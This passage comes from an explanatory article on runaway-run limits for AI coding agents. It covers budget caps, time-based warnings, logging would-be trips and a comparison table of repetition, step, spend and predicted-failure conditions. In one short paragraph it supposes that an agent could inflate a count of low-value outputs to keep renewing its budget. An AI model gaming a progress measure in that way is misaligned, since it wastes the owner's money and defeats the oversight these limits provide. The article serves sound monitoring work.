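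Progress can also pause. Sumner's post charts every commit, or set of changes the agents saved, and shows none between 8 and 11 a.m. on 7 May. He blames the uneven timing of the commits on a disk-speed setting he forgot to raise, which let a single slow search freeze the disk for minutes. An hourly allowance that depended on new commits would have paused the project that morning, but a daily one would not have. Tests on Macs with Intel processors all passed several days before the merge, then failed again in many later builds. A check that required a new best result every day would have tripped there, because the result could not improve once every test had passed.

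Many tasks have no automated check. In one of METR's tests, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. An agent can produce many such designs, so counting them as progress would renew its budget indefinitely. For work like this, a person has to look at a sample before granting more money.

### Warnings before halts

A warning helps only if someone can act on it in time. In the cost example, a run with a $10 cap reaches 80% of the cap at step 153 and the full cap at step 176. If each step takes ten seconds, a warning at 80% gives the owner about four minutes to respond, and a warning at 50% gives about ten. For the Bun port, a warning at 80% of the final cost would have come more than two days before the end.

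The warning should therefore come when a set amount of time is left at the current rate of spending, such as two hours, instead of at a percentage of the limit. The $10 run lasts only about half an hour, which is too short for two hours' notice. For short runs, pausing at the limit and keeping the saved state is better than warning. Sending the agent a message is a poor substitute for pausing, as the reminders in the *DeLoop* experiment showed.

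### Logging trips without acting

Before switching on a new trip condition, an operator can have the harness log when the condition would have tripped and let the run continue. The log should contain the step, the amount spent, the reason for the trip and the run's final result. Wang and colleagues measured their monitor in a similar way, using complete runs to count the successful ones it would have halted.

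A trial like this measures false trips better than detection. At the 1% runaway rate used earlier, 1,000 runs include 990 sound runs and only 10 runaways. If the breaker would have caught 9 of the 10, the operator can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 61% of runaways. Adding artificial runaways, such as an agent whose search tool never finds anything, gives more evidence, but only about the kinds of loop the operator thought of.

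An existing hard cap has to stay on during the trial. With a cap of $50 per run, the 10 runaways could cost up to $500, which is a small price for learning whether the new condition works. The trial should include the most expensive kinds of work, or the condition will first be tested on long work during a real project. As with a predictor's threshold, the operator should count false trips on long runs separately.

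### Four trip conditions compared

The table compares the main trip conditions. "Measured" marks results from experiments. The other cells follow from how each condition works.

| Trip condition | What it catches | What it wrongly stops | How late it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated calls, however cheap, but not an agent that keeps varying them | Measured: about 24% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful runs, if any loop trips it (*DeLoop*) | After a few repeats, which usually cost cents |
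| Steps | Measured: 18–35% of failed coding runs (Wang and colleagues) | Long sound runs; the test allowed it to stop about 5% of successful runs | Measured: late enough to save only 10–12% of tokens (Wang and colleagues) |
| Spend | Any expensive run whose costs the harness can count | Measured: 9 of 24 tasks under a fixed 10-cent cap (Zhang and colleagues) | When the run has spent the allowance, or earlier with a limit on the rate |
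| Predicted failure | Measured: 23–35% of failed coding runs (Wang and colleagues) | Measured: 1–28% of successful runs at one unchanged threshold, depending on the benchmark (Liang and colleagues) | Measured: early enough to save 15–20% of tokens (Wang and colleagues) |

The measurements come from different tasks and settings, so they can't be used to rank all four conditions. The figures for steps and predicted failure can be compared with each other, however, because Wang and colleagues tested both on the same runs. None of the measurements covers agents that work for days.

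Using several trip conditions together catches more runaways, but their false trips add up, as they do when a predictor checks a run repeatedly. An operator should therefore set one limit on false trips across all the conditions, and give most of it to conditions that trigger a pause a person can undo.
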